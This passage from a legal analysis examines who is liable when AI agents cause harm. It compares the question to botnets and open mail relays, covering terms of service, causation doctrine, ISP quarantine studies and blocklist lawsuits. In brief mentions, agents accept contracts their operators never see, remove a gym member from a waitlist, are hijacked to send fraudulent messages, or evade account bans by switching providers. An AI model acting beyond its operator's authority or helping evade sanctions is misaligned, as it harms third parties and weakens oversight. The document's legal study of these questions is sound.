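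| Service | Who is responsible | Indemnity from individuals | Human review | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (consumer terms) | User, for all account activity and for agents acting on their behalf | No | Oversight appropriate to the task | Suspension or closure for a breach or a risk of harm, with an appeal |
| Anthropic (consumer terms) | User, for all account activity and all Actions | Yes, for any claim related to their use | Users agree to check Actions before relying on them | Suspension or closure at any time |
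| GitHub | Human owner of the machine account | Yes, for claims arising from their use | Not required for machine accounts | Suspension or closure at any time, with or without cause |
| Amazon | Account holder | Only for content they post | Not required, but the agent must identify itself | Cancelled orders or a closed account |

### What a harmed stranger gets from the terms

A stranger can't sue the operator for breaking any of these promises, because the operator made them to the company. The main exception is when the parties meant their contract to benefit someone else. The only outside beneficiaries Anthropic names are its own affiliates and suppliers, and they benefit only from its disclaimers and limits on liability.

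Shambaugh has a slightly better argument against the operator than most strangers would, because both had agreed to GitHub's terms. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), one yacht sank another before a race, and the House of Lords held that the owners had a contract with each other because both had entered under the same club's rules. Those rules made an owner who broke them liable for all the damage, so the owner of the sunk yacht could recover more than maritime collision law allowed. The argument probably fails for GitHub's users, because GitHub describes its terms as an agreement "between you and us" and has users release GitHub from any claim over their disputes with one another.

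A stranger suing an operator for negligence could still use the terms as evidence, by pointing out that the operator had agreed to review the agent's communications and then didn't. A court wouldn't have to treat that promise as the legal standard of care, but the operator would have trouble claiming they had never thought about supervision.

A provider's disclaimer doesn't stop a stranger from suing the provider or the operator, just as an open-source licence doesn't bind people who never accepted it. The indemnity only affects who pays in the end.

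Complaining to the platform may help a victim more than suing. The Melbourne gym presumably had agreements with both Bird and the member his agent removed. If the member had complained, the gym could have restored their place on the waitlist and barred the agent without deciding whether anyone had been negligent.

### When the agent clicks "accept"

An agent told to find the cheapest hotel may create accounts on three booking sites and accept terms that its operator never sees. It is uncertain whether those terms bind the operator. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left the formation of contracts by AI out of its statement, and no court appears to have decided the question for an agent built on a language model.

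In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did. The federal E-Sign Act has a similar rule but requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. It is hard to say when an agent's click meets that requirement.

Older cases on automated contracts give limited help. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs on a cryptocurrency exchange had made deals at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the software, because the program did exactly what he had told it. An operator who types "find me a hotel" has not written the steps the agent then takes, and may not know that they include making a contract.

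Most cases would probably depend on the operator's instructions and how the sign-up looked to the website's owner. An operator who says "sign up for whatever you need" has authorised the agent to accept ordinary terms. An operator who asked only for a price comparison has a better argument that they didn't agree to the terms, but courts usually judge agreement by how it looks to the other side. A website owner who receives a real person's email address and card number has good reason to think that the person consented, though less reason if the agent identified itself as an agent, as Amazon requires. An operator who finds out about the account and keeps using it will probably have accepted the terms anyway.

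On GitHub, an agent that registers itself breaks the rule that a human must create the account. Its operator could argue that no human accepted the terms, so there is no indemnity to enforce. GitHub could still close the account, since it doesn't need a contract to refuse service.

An operator whose agent handles her email can also miss changes to existing terms. Anthropic treats a message to the address on a user's account as sufficient legal notice, and Amazon announced its arbitration clause by email. According to PPC Land, Amazon counts continued use of its services as agreement and gives customers no period to opt out. The hobbyist in the invented case has her agent sort her mail. If the agent files such a notice under promotions and then orders printer paper from Amazon, she may have agreed to arbitration without knowing it. She can't rely on ignorance in contract law as she could in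 a criminal case, because a notice can be effective even if nobody reads it.

### How well suspension works

Account suspension is the one sanction that can stop an agent within minutes, because the company doesn't have to prove intent, find the operator or hire a lawyer. OpenAI can close an account if it determines that the user's activity "could cause risk or harm" to anyone, which covers an agent that goes wrong through no fault of its operator.

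An account ban is also easy to get around. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so if one company had closed the operator's account, the agent could have continued on another's model the same day. An operator who downloads a model and runs it at home has no provider account to lose. On GitHub, a banned operator needs only a new email address to start again. Opening a second account may also break the terms, but that does little to deter someone whose real name GitHub doesn't know.

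Suspension is therefore harshest on people who use their own names and rely on the account for other things. Losing an Amazon account hurts a customer far more than losing a GitHub account hurts an anonymous operator. Suspension can also harm the victim's case, because GitHub deletes a closed account's profile and repository content within 90 days, unless the law requires otherwise.

### The hijacked agent under the terms

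If the hobbyist had installed every update and the intruder had used a previously unknown flaw, she would have a good defence to a negligence claim, but the terms would still make her responsible. OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Amazon all hold users responsible for activity under their accounts, and none of those clauses makes an exception for intruders.

She will most likely lose her accounts. Three thousand fraudulent messages are reason enough for the email and messaging companies to suspend her, whoever ordered them, and the model provider could do the same. She may get the accounts back by explaining what happened. She might also have to pay for the intruder's model use over the weekend, unless the provider waives the bill.

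Whether she owes the indemnity is less certain. Anthropic's covers claims related to "your access to, use of, or alleged use of" its services, and she could argue that the intruder's use wasn't hers. Anthropic could point to the words "alleged use" and the clause on account activity. Courts tend to interpret unclear consumer terms against the company that wrote them, so she has a reasonable chance of avoiding the indemnity. OpenAI's clause on agents is narrower because it covers what they do "on your behalf", and an agent obeying an intruder isn't acting on her behalf.

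The terms also give her a duty to report unauthorised access to her accounts, which she can breach through her own fault. Anthropic requires users to report it immediately once they become aware of it, and GitHub requires them to do so promptly. She can't have breached that duty over the weekend, when she didn't know about the intrusion. But if she discovers it on Monday and only switches off the laptop, the intruder may still have her keys, and she becomes responsible for the delay in reporting as well as the break-in.

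None of this helps the man who lost $4,000, because the hobbyist made these promises to the companies and not to him.

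## Owners of botnet-infected computers

The man who lost $4,000 and the shop that lost its busiest day can recover money from the hobbyist only if they show that she is liable for losses a criminal caused. This problem is much older than AI agents. Criminals have used other people's computers to attack strangers for more than 25 years, and lawyers have argued for nearly as long about whether the owners should pay.

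### How a botnet works

A botnet is a network of computers that an outsider has infected with malicious software and controls without their owners' knowledge. Chandler's *Liability for Botnet Attacks* describes how criminals build and use one. The software gets into a computer through an unpatched flaw, a weak password, an email attachment or a malicious website. It then connects to a channel the criminal controls and waits for commands. The criminal may use it to send spam, search for passwords or join a denial-of-service attack, as the hobbyist's laptop did against the shop. In such an attack, thousands of machines send a website so many requests that real visitors can't get through.

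Hijacked computers are cheap. Chandler cites 2004 prices of five to ten cents each, and also describes a businessman who paid $1,000 for attacks that cost his competitors over $2 million.

Owners rarely notice an infection, because software that slowed the computer down would risk discovery. This is one reason police have usually treated them as victims. Another is that the intruder broke into their computers. An owner who doesn't know the computer is being used in an attack lacks the knowledge that computer misuse statutes require. Police also want people to report infections, and people would be less willing to do so if reporting could get them sued.

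### Why some lawyers wanted owners to pay

In February 2000 a fifteen-year-old Canadian who called himself Mafiaboy took down the websites of CNN, Amazon, eBay and others, using hijacked computers that belonged mainly to universities. Henderson and Yarbrough (2002) cite official damage estimates as high as $1.7 billion in *Suing the Insecure*. A teenager could not pay that much, so they ask whether the victims could sue the owners of the hijacked machines.

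They argue that owners should owe a duty of care, because attacks of this kind were common, well publicised and often preventable with free updates. They compare an owner who ignores an update to a motorist who keeps driving a car that has been recalled for losing control. A home user might have to install available updates and buy a firewall (a program that blocks unwanted connections), which cost about $40 at the time. A university with hundreds of computers would have to do much more.

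Kenneally (2001), in *Stepping on the Digital Scale*, also favours a duty that individual users share with software makers, internet providers and businesses. An unprotected computer endangers everyone it can reach, whereas an unlocked front door mainly puts the householder's own belongings at risk. Kenneally thinks that press coverage of attacks makes it harder for users to plead ignorance.

Chandler's economic explanation is that owners do too little about security because it takes their own money and time, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise receive the spam or suffer the attack. Making owners pay for the harm would, in theory, correct this.

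The precautions may be more of a burden than they seem. Heverly, in *More Is Different*, points out that updates sometimes break other programs, that home users have no technical staff, and that even a careful owner's computer can be infected through a flaw nobody knows about. This 2020 argument is less convincing for ordinary laptops, which now mostly update themselves, than for OpenClaw, whose operators have to keep up with frequent updates.

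### The thief and the car key

An owner's most natural defence is that a criminal caused the harm. Courts often accept that a later crime breaks the link between someone's carelessness and the damage. *Free Radicals in Cyberspace* (de Villiers, 2005) gives the example of a mechanic who fails to fasten a car's wheels properly. A wheel comes off and strands the driver on a busy road. If an inattentive motorist then hits the driver, the mechanic and the motorist are both liable, but if a passing murderer shoots the driver, only the murderer is.

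An exception applies to people who encourage "free radicals", de Villiers's term for those who aren't deterred by the threat of a lawsuit, such as children, anonymous crowds and criminals. If the law let a careless but solvent person shift the blame to them, nobody would have a reason to take care. De Villiers concludes that the exception covers whoever was responsible for a security flaw that a hacker later exploited. The likely defendant is a company that sold faulty software. It is harder to extend the exception to a home user who merely missed an update, because that person has done little to encourage anyone.

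In the closest older cases, a thief takes a car whose owner left the key inside, drives badly and injures someone, who then sues the owner. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), California's Supreme Court held that an owner who left the key in an ordinary parked car owed no duty to a motorcyclist the thief hit. California courts make exceptions for "special circumstances". Heverly's examples include a 26-ton bulldozer left unlocked, a partly loaded truck left for a long time in a rough area, and a car park where the attendant was known to leave keys in cars despite earlier thefts.

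Other courts have also reached different results. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a federal appeals court in Washington held a truck's owner liable after an employee left the truck unlocked in an alley with the key inside and a thief ran someone over. A city ordinance prohibited leaving vehicles that way, and the court thought it existed partly to prevent such accidents. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), an English bus company left a minibus unlocked near a pub for hours with the key in the ignition. Someone took it and killed a cyclist, and the Court of Appeal rejected her husband's claim.

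Chandler relied on Canadian rulings that had held owners of stolen cars liable when both the theft and the injury were foreseeable, but Canada's Supreme Court has since made such claims harder. In *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018), two drunk teenagers took an unlocked car from a garage and crashed it, and the passenger suffered a severe brain injury. A jury had put 37% of the blame on the garage. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the evidence showed only that someone might steal a car, not that the thief might drive it dangerously.

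A botnet's victim could overcome that objection more easily, because most car thieves want a car and don't want to hurt anyone, whereas people who hijack computers for a botnet usually want to use them against others. Kenneally makes a similar point about companies with insecure servers. On the other hand, a driver can easily notice a key left in the ignition. Heverly stresses that the owner of a hijacked computer may have no idea that anything is wrong, and can keep using it without hurting anyone until the intruder gives an order.

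### One loss from 1,000 computers

A botnet's victim faces another difficulty that doesn't arise in the car cases, because each computer contributes so little to the attack. Suppose that 1,000 hijacked home computers flood a retailer's website and cause a single loss of $500,000. Every owner was careless, every computer sent the same amount of traffic, and 600 computers would have been enough to take the site down.

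The usual test of causation is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. If any one owner had installed the updates, 999 computers would still have attacked and the site would still have gone down. So no owner's carelessness counts as a cause, and the retailer gets nothing from any of them, although their computers together supplied the whole attack. If the site could have withstood 999 computers but not 1,000, every owner's carelessness would count. Under this test, the result depends on how many more computers the criminal had than the attack needed, which has nothing to do with how careful anyone was.

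Courts sometimes relax the test to avoid results like this. In a 1920 Minnesota case that Heverly discusses, a railway carelessly started a fire that merged with another and burned a house. The court let the jury hold the railway liable if its fire was a substantial factor, even if the other fire would have destroyed the house anyway. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* extends this to contributions too small to do the damage alone. In its example, three people carelessly lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff. Any two would have been enough, but all three count as causes. The UK Supreme Court used a similar example of twenty people pushing a bus in a 2021 insurance case.

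English law calls the more generous test "material contribution". In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker became ill from breathing dust, only some of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust it should have removed had made a material contribution to the illness, meaning one that was more than negligible.

One computer in a thousand supplies 0.1% of the traffic, which a court could well call negligible. The *Restatement* has a separate rule that excuses someone whose carelessness made only a trivial contribution to the harm. Neither English nor American law sets a fixed percentage for what counts as trivial. Heverly mentions 5%, 10% and 20% as figures a court might consider. A defendant in this example would have to own 50 of the 1,000 computers to reach 5%.

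If a court found that 0.1% was enough, it would still have to decide how much each owner owes. When several people cause a loss that can't be divided, the traditional rule lets the victim collect all of it from any one of them. A website outage looks like a loss of this kind, because the site is either up or down. The retailer could then demand $500,000 from a single owner, who would have to pursue the other 999 for their shares. Many American states have replaced that rule, at least for some losses, with one that limits each defendant's payment to their own share, which here would be $500.

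| Approach | Is one careless owner liable? | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| "But for" test, 600 computers needed | No | $0 |
| "But for" test, all 1,000 needed | Yes | $500 or $500,000, depending on the rule about shares |
| Material contribution, 0.1% treated as negligible | No | $0 |
| Material contribution, each owner pays a share | Yes | $500 |
| Material contribution, any owner can be made to pay everything | Yes | $500,000, with a right to recover $499,500 from the others |

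The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). Thousands of offenders had possessed images of a woman's abuse as a child, and each had added to her losses, which totaled about $3.4 million. The Court ruled that one offender had to pay something but not the full amount, and told the lower courts to set a sum that reflected his part in the harm. Those offenders had acted deliberately, so the ruling only weakly supports making careless people pay.

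### Whom the writers would hold responsible

Heverly thinks it plainly unfair that one home user could be liable for the whole loss, and fears that people would disconnect from the internet to avoid the risk. Heverly therefore proposes that courts group owners mainly by how much computing and network power they control. Owners with a lot of it, who mostly run businesses online, would have a duty to secure their systems. Home users would have that duty only if their machines played a significant part in the damage, which would almost never happen in practice. A small business with fifteen infected computers might be liable to another small business but not to Google.

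Under this scheme, a victim gets nothing if the botnet consists entirely of home computers. Heverly accepts that, partly because it gives website operators a reason to keep improving their own defences.

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, are less worried about fairness to careless users. Such users are easy to trace, since they don't know how to hide, and most could afford to pay for their small share of the damage. But identifying and suing them would cost too much. If each lawsuit in the example cost $2,000, the retailer would spend $2 million to recover $500,000. Lichtman and Posner would make internet providers bear some of the responsibility, because providers can spot suspicious traffic and cut it off. Chandler agrees that suing individuals would be inefficient, particularly when many of them live abroad, and would hold providers liable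 if they fail to take reasonable steps. Chandler had already argued that companies that sell unreasonably insecure software should be liable.

Negligence law also rarely compensates people who have lost only money. Heverly believes an American court would treat an attack on a server as physical harm, and cites *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), in which a judge ordered a company to stop its software from burdening eBay's servers. But that case concerned trespass, which requires deliberate interference, so it doesn't show that a careless owner would have to pay for a retailer's lost sales.

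### Whether any court has held a home user liable

No court appears to have ordered a home user, in a reported case, to pay damages because an intruder used their computer in an attack. Kenneally wrote in 2001 that no court had directly decided whether anyone was liable for failing to secure a computer. A year later, Henderson and Yarbrough were surprised that nobody had sued, and suggested that companies feared becoming the next defendant. Heverly's 2020 survey of the law cites no ruling against a home user.

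Courts have come closer to the question in cases about home Wi-Fi. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a man whose router still had its factory password. Someone had used his connection to share a song illegally while he was on holiday. The court held that he had to secure the router and could be ordered to prevent a repeat, but didn't owe damages. In *AF Holdings v. Doe* (2012), a federal judge in California dismissed a negligence claim against a man who had allegedly left his Wi-Fi open to someone who then shared a film. One of her reasons was that he had no duty to protect the copyright owner from strangers.

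The lack of rulings may mean only that nobody has found it worth spending thousands of dollars on a lawsuit to recover a few hundred, so it doesn't prove that owners have no duty.

### What internet providers and police did instead

Most of the effort went into cleaning up infected computers. Internet providers are well placed to help because they know which customer is using a connection and can contact or disconnect that customer. Several countries, including Australia, Germany and Ireland, set up national centres to support this work.

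The centres seem to have achieved little against Conficker, a worm that began spreading through Windows computers in 2008. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) counted infections using a sinkhole, a server that security researchers control and infected machines contact instead of the criminal's. Nearly a million machines still had the worm six years after defenders cut it off from its creators. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. Countries with national centres did no better than others, which the researchers called "somewhat surprising, and disappointing" (The Register, 2015). Differences in technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between countries.

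Conficker is a hard test for such centres, because its creators had abandoned it and owners and providers had little reason to prioritise removing it. But a neglected infection can be a sign of others. The Register reported that about 284,000 of the machines also had GameOver Zeus, a program that stole banking details.

Disconnecting customers works better than leaving them alone. A provider can put an infected customer in a "walled garden", where only instructions for removing the infection and a few essential sites will load. Çetin, Altena and colleagues studied 1,208 home customers whom a medium-sized provider quarantined between April and October 2017. On the first two occasions, customers could release themselves by clicking a button, and about two-thirds did. Even so, 71% of those who released themselves had removed the infection during the first quarantine. The study doesn't show how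 many would have removed it without being quarantined.

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied 220 customers of one internet provider who had devices infected with Mirai, malware that targets cameras, video recorders and other household devices. They combined an observational study with a trial that randomly assigned customers to quarantine, an email or no message. To see who was still infected, they used decoy devices and monitored unused internet addresses, which little besides scanning software has reason to contact.

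Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were free of the infection. Among customers who received no message, in this network and two others, the figure was between 58% and 74%. Quarantine therefore probably raised the cleanup rate by 18 to 34 percentage points. The emails made no measurable difference. Many infections cleared up without any message because Mirai disappears when someone restarts the device. Infections that survive a restart would be harder to remove.

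Police have gone further and removed malware from people's computers. In 2011, the US Department of Justice obtained a court order to replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. The new servers sent infected computers a command to stop running the malware, and the FBI later removed it from computers whose owners agreed. Since December 2016, a federal rule has allowed a single judge to approve remote searches of hijacked computers across the country.

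The FBI no longer always asks owners before removing malware from their computers. In August 2023, with a judge's approval, it took over the Qakbot botnet, in which it had identified more than 700,000 infected computers worldwide, and made infected computers download a program that uninstalled the malware. In an operation announced in January 2024, it deleted malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers had been using to hide their activities. Many of the routers were too old to receive security updates, and restarting one could leave it open to infection again. The government treated the owners as victims and asked none of them to pay.

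### When a hijacked agent's operator is no longer only a victim

The hobbyist's laptop was one of several thousand machines that attacked the shop. If the shop sued her, it would face every problem in the example above and would almost certainly lose.

The fraudulent messages are different because all 3,000 came from her accounts. If the intruder got in through a flaw that an update would have fixed, her failure to install it was a "but for" cause of the man's $4,000 loss. She could argue that the intruder would otherwise have hijacked someone else's agent. Henderson and Yarbrough anticipate this argument and reply that people shouldn't escape liability just because many others are equally careless. The intruder might also never have messaged the man from someone else's account.

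She would still have two good defences against him: he lost only money, and the intruder's crime came between her carelessness and that loss. He could compare her agent to the bulldozer, since the agent was powerful and people had publicised the danger of leaving it unprotected. But the vehicle cases involved physical harm. Until she learns of the intrusion, she is best described as a careless victim who will probably not have to compensate him.

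Moskowitz (2012), in *Cyber Negligence*, asks when an owner's laziness should become blameworthy, comparing a gun in a locked safe with one left on the kitchen counter or in the driveway, but leaves the question open. English cases on land suggest that the answer depends on what the owner knew. In *Sedleigh-Denfield v O'Callaghan* (1940), workmen laid a drainage pipe on a landowner's property without permission and put its grating in the wrong place. The people responsible for the land knew about the pipe and used it for almost three years. When it blocked and flooded a neighbour's land, they were liable, although trespassers had created the danger. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread next door. The owners were not liable, largely because nobody had told them about earlier break-ins and small fires.

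These cases concern damage to neighbouring property, so a court would have to extend them to cover a hijacked agent. Their reasoning still fits well. An operator who knows an intruder is using her agent can no longer say the crime was outside her control, because she may be the only person who can stop it.

Suppose the hobbyist had opened her provider's email at four o'clock on Saturday and learned that someone had taken over her laptop and was attacking a named shop. If she left the laptop on until Monday, the intruder's crime would no longer be much of a defence to claims over what happened next. The email didn't mention the messages, but anyone who learns that a stranger controls her laptop can foresee misuse of the accounts on it. The man could rely on the warning only if his loss came after she had had time to act, so it would make no difference to his claim if he had handed over his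 bank details on Saturday morning.

The warning would help the shop much less, because thousands of other machines would have kept the site down even if she had switched off her laptop at once. Being warned weakens her argument about the intruder, but it doesn't make her share of the attack any larger.

Because both victims lost only money, an English court might reject their claims even if the agent's owner had received a clear warning. She would face a much greater risk of liability if the intruder had used her agent to cause someone physical harm.

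In the original story, she didn't open the email until Monday. The courts in the land cases also considered what owners should have known, but few people would call it careless to leave an email from an internet provider unread over a weekend. Leaving it for a month would be harder to defend. She might also never see the email, since her agent sorts her mail and the intruder could tell it to delete the warning. Quarantine would have cut off the laptop on Saturday, whether or not she read the email.

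How much a person running an agent has to do after a warning depends partly on her abilities. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), an Australian landowner cut down a tree that lightning had set on fire but left it to burn itself out, and the fire spread to his neighbours' land. The Privy Council, then Australia's highest court of appeal, held him liable because he could easily have put the fire out with water. It added that the law expects less of people with little money or strength. Anyone can switch off a laptop, but replacing every password and key the agent held takes more knowledge. A court might forgive a beginner for missing one, though probably not for ignoring clear instructions in the warning.

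A second hijacking would be much harder to excuse. Kenneally argues that ignorance is a weaker excuse once an earlier infection has put a user on notice. If the hobbyist switched the same outdated version back on in July and another intruder used the same flaw to send another 3,000 messages, she could hardly claim she hadn't known this could happen.

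## Open mail relays, and how far the comparisons fit

An open relay is a mail server configured to let any stranger send mail through it, so spammers can use it without breaking in. Operators could close a relay by changing a setting, whereas most owners of infected computers never chose the fault that harmed strangers. From the late 1990s, engineers, volunteers and eventually governments pressed operators to close their relays, and nearly all did, without victims having to sue them. Relays are therefore a more encouraging precedent for AI agents than botnets are, provided the comparison holds.

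### How a relay works, and why so many were open

A mail server has two proper jobs, taking in mail for its own users and sending out mail from them. When another machine connects to deliver a message, it gives its name, the sender's address and the recipient's address. Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs*, points out that anyone can easily forge the first two. The server therefore has to rely on the recipient's address and on the network address or name of the machine that has connected. Lindberg suggests this check:

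1. If the recipient is one of the server's own users, accept the message.
2. If the connecting machine is authorised, such as a computer in the company's office, accept the message and pass it on.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

An open relay forwards email from anyone to anyone. A spammer anywhere can send it one message with a long list of recipients, and the relay will deliver a copy to each. If the relay belongs to a respectable company, the spam arrives from that company's server, and recipients who block the server also lose the company's genuine mail.

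Open relays were useful on the early internet. The Florida Attorney General's *Tips for Reducing SPAM* describes them as a leftover from a time when they helped mail travel between different networks. According to *The return of the open relays* (2013), a history by Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, most mail servers were still open in 1997. Equipment failures were more common than abuse, and an open relay let people send mail when their own server was down.

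Around 1997, the company Cyber Promotions began sending spam on a huge scale. When administrators blocked its servers, it used other companies' servers as relays without permission. It sent thousands of messages through each relay, often using up the owner's whole internet connection, and then moved on to the next. The relays' administrators spent hours cleaning up. Lindberg therefore treats the relay's operator as a victim, calling the relay "innocent" and the spammer's use of it theft of service.

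### Technical advice and safer defaults

Lindberg's recommendations appeared in February 1999 as RFC 2505, part of the series in which internet engineers publish standards and advice. The main requirement is that mail software "MUST be able to" refuse unauthorised relaying. It applies to the people who write the software, and Lindberg says the document is not generally a guide to running a server.

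Operators still argued about whether it bound them. In May 2001, one member of a network operators' mailing list called it a rule against open relaying. Halmu (2001) replied that it was only a statement of best practice, comparable to the Surgeon General's health warnings. Halmu was right that nobody could enforce it, but a court might well have considered it when deciding what a reasonable operator would do.

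Changes to the software probably mattered more than the wording. Spamhaus recalls that administrators could at first secure some mail programs only with an unofficial patch, which they were reluctant to install. Developers then made their programs refuse open relaying by default. Sendmail, the most widely used mail program at the time, did so with version 8.9 in May 1998. From then on, anyone who installed the current version had to change the default to create an open relay.

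### Blocklists

Administrators of existing servers had little reason to upgrade, since most of the spam went to other people. Blocklists, which are shared lists of addresses from which other networks refuse traffic, gave them a reason. CircleID's *History of SMTP* traces the first ones to administrators who had closed their own relays and decided to refuse mail from other people's open relays. They published their lists through the domain name system, the internet's address directory, so a mail server could look up each connecting machine and reject it if it was listed.

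The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), a Californian non-profit, ran the best-known list, which covered sources of spam, networks that supported spammers and networks that allowed open relaying. The law professor David Post, in *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law Making in Cyberspace*, describes MAPS as coordinating "a kind of group boycott" by internet providers. The Open Relay Behaviour-modification System (ORBS), which Alan Brown ran in New Zealand, concentrated on open relays.

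Blocklisting an open relay worked because it hurt the operator, and it didn't require anyone to prove carelessness or calculate damages. Other networks began rejecting the operator's ordinary mail, its staff complained, and the administrator found out that the server was open. The administrator then upgraded the software or changed the settings and asked the blocklist's maintainers to remove the server's address.

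### The Federal Trade Commission's letters

Governments joined in late. In 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), with officials from several American states and four other countries, wrote to the administrators of 1,000 open relays. Tech Monitor reported that the letter, sent in 11 languages, explained to administrators that fixing their servers would protect their own systems from misuse.

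A larger campaign, Operation Secure Your Server, followed in January 2004. The FTC (2004) and 36 other agencies announced letters to tens of thousands of operators whose servers might be open relays or open proxies. Open proxies pass on other traffic as well as mail. The FTC called these operators "unwitting" and warned that spam could damage their reputations. It advised them to install updates, have someone check regularly for unauthorised use, and set up an address where outsiders could report abuse.

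The FTC didn't threaten any penalty in the letters. As Techdirt's *Feds Going After Open Relays* noted, running an open relay wasn't illegal, so the FTC could only try to educate people. The new federal spam law, the CAN-SPAM Act, targeted spammers who misused other people's computers, not the owners of those computers.

The FTC's information was sometimes out of date. Edwards (2004), who managed an internet provider's abuse team, describes in *Operation 'Secure Your Server'* receiving a notice in May 2003 about a relay that had been closed since May 2002. The FTC later used the same approach for home computers in botnets. eWeek's *FTC Urges ISPs to Crack Down on Spam Zombies* reports that this time the agency wrote to internet providers and suggested they consider cutting off infected machines.

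### Why open relays disappeared

The best figures come from *Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (2002) by Paul Hoffman of the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association. Hoffman took a random sample of 500 mail servers on five occasions and tried to send a message through each one to an outside address.

| Date of test | Servers that delivered the message | Share |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 259 | 51.8% |
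| July 1998 | 182 | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 88 | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 32 | 6.4% |
| August 2002 | 2 | 0.4% |

The FTC's letters came after this fall, so they can't have caused it. Botnets can't explain much of it either. According to Spamhaus, spammers moved to open proxies and then to infected computers in 2003, but the share of open relays in Hoffman's tests had already dropped by 88% by January 2001.

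Spamhaus, by contrast, reports that the number of active open relays grew through 2001, levelled off at between 200,000 and 250,000 in 2002, and then declined. Both accounts may be right. Hoffman drew his samples from the addresses of people on the consortium's mailing lists, whose servers were probably better run than most. He also measured the share of servers that were open relays, which could fall while their number rose because the total number of servers was growing quickly. The later decline in Spamhaus's count may owe more to botnets than to operators closing relays, since a relay that spammers stop using is no longer active even if it stays open.

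Nobody seems to have separated the effect of safer defaults from that of blocking, and the two worked together. New defaults helped only if administrators upgraded their servers, and blocking often pushed them to do so. Later events suggest that the defaults had the more lasting effect. Most of the blocklists devoted to relays closed after spammers moved on. When spammers returned to relays in 2012 and 2013, Spamhaus listed about 4,000 in two years, a small fraction of the earlier number. Most of these were properly configured mail servers that had become open relays because administrators had placed firewalls or spam filters in front of them. The server relayed outside messages forwarded by the firewall or filter because they appeared to come from the internal network.

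Hoffman found that spam rose significantly while open relays almost vanished from his sample, and he concluded that the two were unrelated. That conclusion is too strong, because spam might have risen even faster if the relays had stayed open. But Lindberg had predicted in 1999 that if 99% of servers refused to relay, spammers would find the other 1% or deliver their mail directly. Safer agents probably won't end online fraud either, since fraudsters could likewise find the remaining unsafe agents or use other methods.

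### Complaints against the blocklists

Blocklists could harm people who had done nothing wrong. *Pallorium, Inc. v. Jared* (2007) involved a detective agency that depended on email and was on a list of open relays. Stephen Jared had built the list because he was tired of spam, and he gave it away for free. At one point, networks checked between 12% and 20% of all email against it. The California Court of Appeal's opinion records that when the agency's president phoned to report a mistake, Jared swore at him, the president threatened to sue, and Jared hung up.

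Spam Resource's *Joe Jared Wins* (2007) reports that Jared's own later tests showed the server wasn't an open relay, and that he didn't know how it had been listed. The agency still lost, because Section 230, which usually shields websites from claims over visitors' posts, also protects people who supply the technical means to block material they consider objectionable. The court held that it didn't matter whether Jared's list blocked too much. The decision is unpublished, so lawyers generally can't cite it as precedent in California's courts, but it shows how little an American operator could do about a mistaken listing.

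Courts in New Zealand were more willing to step in. In 2001 the internet provider Xtra's parent company, another provider and the accounting firm KPMG sued Brown over their inclusion in ORBS, and the High Court ordered him to remove them for the time being. Xtra denied that its servers were open relays. In the *New Zealand Herald*, Foreman quotes its marketing manager as saying that services like ORBS were "open to abuse by one individual". Gifford reported in the same newspaper that Brown's internet company collapsed soon afterwards and ORBS closed with it. The Register's *Ex-ORBS owner loses defamation suit* (2001) says that Brown was close to bankruptcy after several court cases. The defamation suit, brought by the former head of the country's domain registry, cost him NZ$42,000.

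Most of the companies that sued MAPS sent or hosted bulk email, and their complaints had little to do with relays. InternetNews' *MAPS, Harris Interactive Put Aside Differences* reports that the polling firm Harris Interactive sued both MAPS and providers that used its list. The bulk mailer Exactis obtained a court order against MAPS and, according to ClickZ's *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS*, its side objected to "extortionate vigilante control of the Internet". A judge denied Media3 an injunction because MAPS's description of the company as "spam-friendly" appeared to be accurate, according to McCullagh (2001) in *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List*.

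The usual defence of blocklists was that they blocked nothing themselves. A former MAPS employee argued in Spam Resource's *Ramblings about MAPS and RBL* (2001) that mail bounced only where a network's operators had chosen to use the list. This argument answers the charge of censorship well, but it doesn't help the customers of those networks. Foreman spoke to a man whose overseas email account had stopped receiving messages from Xtra's users. He had never chosen a blocklist, and his company had lost business because of the blocking.

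In *Busting Blocks*, the law professor Jonathan Ezor argued that American law should hold blocklists to a higher standard of care and let people go to court when other remedies failed. Goldman's *Ezor on Email Blocklists* summarises his more practical proposals: objective criteria, an appeals process, and listings that affect as few innocent addresses as possible. These seem modest enough to ask even of volunteers. Keeping a record of why each address was listed would probably have spared Jared a lawsuit.

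### Open Wi-Fi in Germany

An open Wi-Fi network resembles an open mail relay because strangers' traffic appears to come from its owner. Unlike relay operators, owners of open Wi-Fi in Germany faced legal claims. After a 2010 ruling against a man who had kept his router's factory password, copyright owners could get court orders against people with badly secured Wi-Fi, but not damages.

The court's standard was fairly mild. According to Schweda's *BGH Finds WLAN Operator Liable* (2010), private owners had to take the security measures that were normal for households when they bought the router, but they didn't have to keep up with the latest technology. A newer statute capped what they might owe for the copyright owner's warning letter at €100, which Associated Press' *German court orders wireless passwords for all* (2010) misreported as a fine.

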